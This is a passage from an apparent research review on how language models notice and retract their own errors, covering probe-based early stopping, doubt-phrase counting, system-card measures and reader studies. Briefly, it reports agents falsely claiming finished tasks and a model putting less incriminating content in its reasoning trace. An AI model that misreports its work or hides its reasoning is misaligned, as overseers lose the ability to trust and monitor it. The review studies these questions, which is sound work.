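Suppose $r$ is 0.3 and the model begins a problem with a 60% chance of success. A rule that decides only at the start would let it continue to the end. If the model then makes a bad assumption and its chance drops to 20%, the dynamic rule stops it. But a mistake that the model usually notices and fixes doesn't trigger a stop. $V_t$ stays high in that case because it measures the final answer, not the latest step.

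To estimate $V_t$, the researchers collected complete solutions, marked each as right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict that mark from the activations at every token. They prove that, with perfect estimates, the dynamic rule does at least as well on average as the same rule applied only at the start. But it can do worse than deciding at some fixed later point, because a solution that looks poor early sometimes recovers.

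The next table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, among the 10% of problems that each method let the model answer.

| Model | Answering everything | Best method deciding at the start | Best method deciding at token 100 | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

On 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would normally get 160 right and 840 wrong. The dynamic rule would leave 100 answers, 64 of them right, compared with 34 right out of 100 for the best decision at the start. The text the model writes therefore provides a good deal of new evidence about whether it will succeed. The gains were smaller on easier problems and at lower abstention rates. On grade-school maths, abstaining on 10% of problems raised accuracy from about 87% to 92%.

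Here a probe, rather than the model, decides to abandon the answer partway through, and the output then stops. Both models write their working as part of the reply, so a chatbot that displayed the text as it was generated would leave the user with an unfinished solution and no explanation. The rule also depends on judging the answer as a whole. A biography with nine true claims and a false birthplace would need a separate estimate for each claim, as in Goodfire's system.

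### Counting expressions of doubt

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, read the trace instead of the activations. They compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that reasoning models use more often on unanswerable maths problems. The software measures how often a model normally uses these phrases on answerable problems, and stops the model if they accumulate unusually fast.

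One of their two rules looks at the gaps between phrases. If the average gap is $\mu$ tokens with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $N_t$ phrases have appeared by token $t$, the software calculates

$$Z_t = \frac{N_t - t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

The numerator is the number of phrases above the expected count, and the denominator is the normal variation in that count. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ both at 200, the expected count in 1,000 tokens is five phrases. If the software checks eight times and is set to allow a 5% risk of stopping a good solution, the threshold for $Z_t$ is about 2.5, so it would stop the model at eleven phrases.

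The other rule counts phrases per token and sets its threshold from the highest values seen on answerable problems. Xie and colleagues compared both rules with other signals on four sets of maths problems, averaging over 12 reasoning models. The ranges below cover the four sets.

| Signal | Answerable problems stopped | Unanswerable problems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 0.6–20.7% | 8.6–61.5% |
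| Entropy over possible answers | 1.3–19.4% | 15.3–55.5% |
| Gaps between doubt phrases | 0.8–3.8% | 46.8–71.2% |
| Doubt phrases per token | 2.6–5.5% | 48.7–75.3% |

Without intervention, the models abstained on at most 9% of the unanswerable problems in each set. The doubt in their traces was therefore informative, but the models seldom acted on it.

The evidence on whether probes transfer to new datasets is mixed. Davidov and colleagues' probe worked well when trained on one maths set and tested on another. Xie and colleagues tested a different kind of probe, which predicts whether a question is answerable. When it monitored a DeepSeek model on two unfamiliar sets, it wrongly stopped the model on about 31% of answerable problems. The rule based on gaps did so on at most 2% of them.

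Counting phrases has an obvious blind spot for factual errors. A model that confidently recalls "Berlin" writes no doubt phrases, so nothing stops it.

### What system cards measure

System cards are developers' reports on how they tested a model before release. They include measurements of abstention and false claims, but little direct evidence about retraction in a visible answer.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models are trained to "recognize their mistakes" while thinking, before they respond. This statement describes the training and applies only to the reasoning trace. OpenAI also reports that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If models become more selective about what they write in the trace, researchers will find it harder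 to tell from the trace what a model noticed and ignored.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on factual questions answered without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The card's honesty section has headings for factual hallucinations, self-recognition bias, copying of answers and MASK, which tests whether a model will assert what it knows to be false. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also lists tests of false premises and invented inputs, but none of these headings mentions retraction.

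Outside tests have a similar focus. *Behold Mythos!* reports that on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Claude Fable 5 ranked first among tested models for factual recall but fifteenth for declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model good at recognising which ones it lacks. But the ranking doesn't measure what Fable 5 does after it gives a wrong answer. Two models could make the same 200 errors, and one could retract half of them in the next sentence.

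Developers already collect and grade the answers, so they could also publish the recall and precision of retractions.

### Admissions on request

Some newer work asks a model to report its faults after it has answered. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is teaching AI models to 'confess' when they hallucinate* describes OpenAI research that gave a model a second output channel for these reports. The model learns to state whether it followed its instructions, where it may have fallen short or hallucinated, and what it was unsure about.

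A confession of this kind resembles an answer to a verification question more than a retraction, because the model is asked for it every time. The original answer also stays unchanged, so a user who reads only that answer still sees the false claim that Meitner was born in Berlin. Comparing how often a model confesses with how often it retracts unprompted could still be informative. If a model confessed to 60% of its false claims but retracted only 5% of them unprompted, most of its failures to retract would come from control rather than monitoring.

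Coding agents provide a less artificial case, since they usually finish a job by summarising what they did and can use the summary to admit that something doesn't work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, cites Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of code, which were 4.6% for the earlier model Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. If these figures are right, models can become much more honest about finished work. But an agent may truthfully report a failure that it never denied, so an honest summary is not necessarily a retraction.

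### How readers respond to a correction

A retraction is useful only if the reader notices it and stops relying on the false claim. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, studied readers' preferences in a system where a tiny model on a device such as a smartwatch immediately displays the first few words of a reply and a large model in the cloud continues it. The large model can't delete a bad opening, so any correction it makes is visible to the reader.

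The large model had to correct course in 3.7% of replies when the opening was four words long, 8.4% when it was eight, and 16.4% when it was sixteen. The researchers tried three ways for it to recover. It could write "Correction:" and state the problem, move smoothly to the right answer as a fluent speaker would, or make a joke of the mistake. Fifteen people each ranked the three versions for ten queries. They liked the smooth recovery best and the explicit correction least.

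The study measured what people preferred, not what they believed afterwards. A smooth recovery may please readers partly because they don't notice that anything was wrong. The researchers write in one description of this method that the model doesn't flag the error, and in another that it acknowledges the error naturally. Some of the bad openings were unhelpful rather than false, so a formal correction may have seemed excessive.

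If such preferences are common, a reward model trained on people's choices might score answers that drift from "Berlin" to "Vienna" higher than answers that say plainly that "Berlin" was wrong.

Research on human memory gives another reason to measure belief directly. People tend to keep relying on a claim after they have read and understood its retraction, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect". The effect is often weaker when the retraction includes an alternative to the claim. This suggests that "she was born in Vienna" may help a reader more than "I am not sure that is right", if the replacement is true. Most of this research concerns news reports and similar texts, so the size of the effect may differ when a chatbot corrects itself a sentence later.

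In a direct experiment, researchers could give each person one of four versions of the Meitner biography: one that never mentions Berlin, one that leaves the false birthplace uncorrected, one that retracts it, and one that corrects it. After a delay, they could ask where she probably went to school, a question that depends on the birthplace without mentioning it. They could also include a version that wrongly retracts a true birthplace, to measure how much harm that does.
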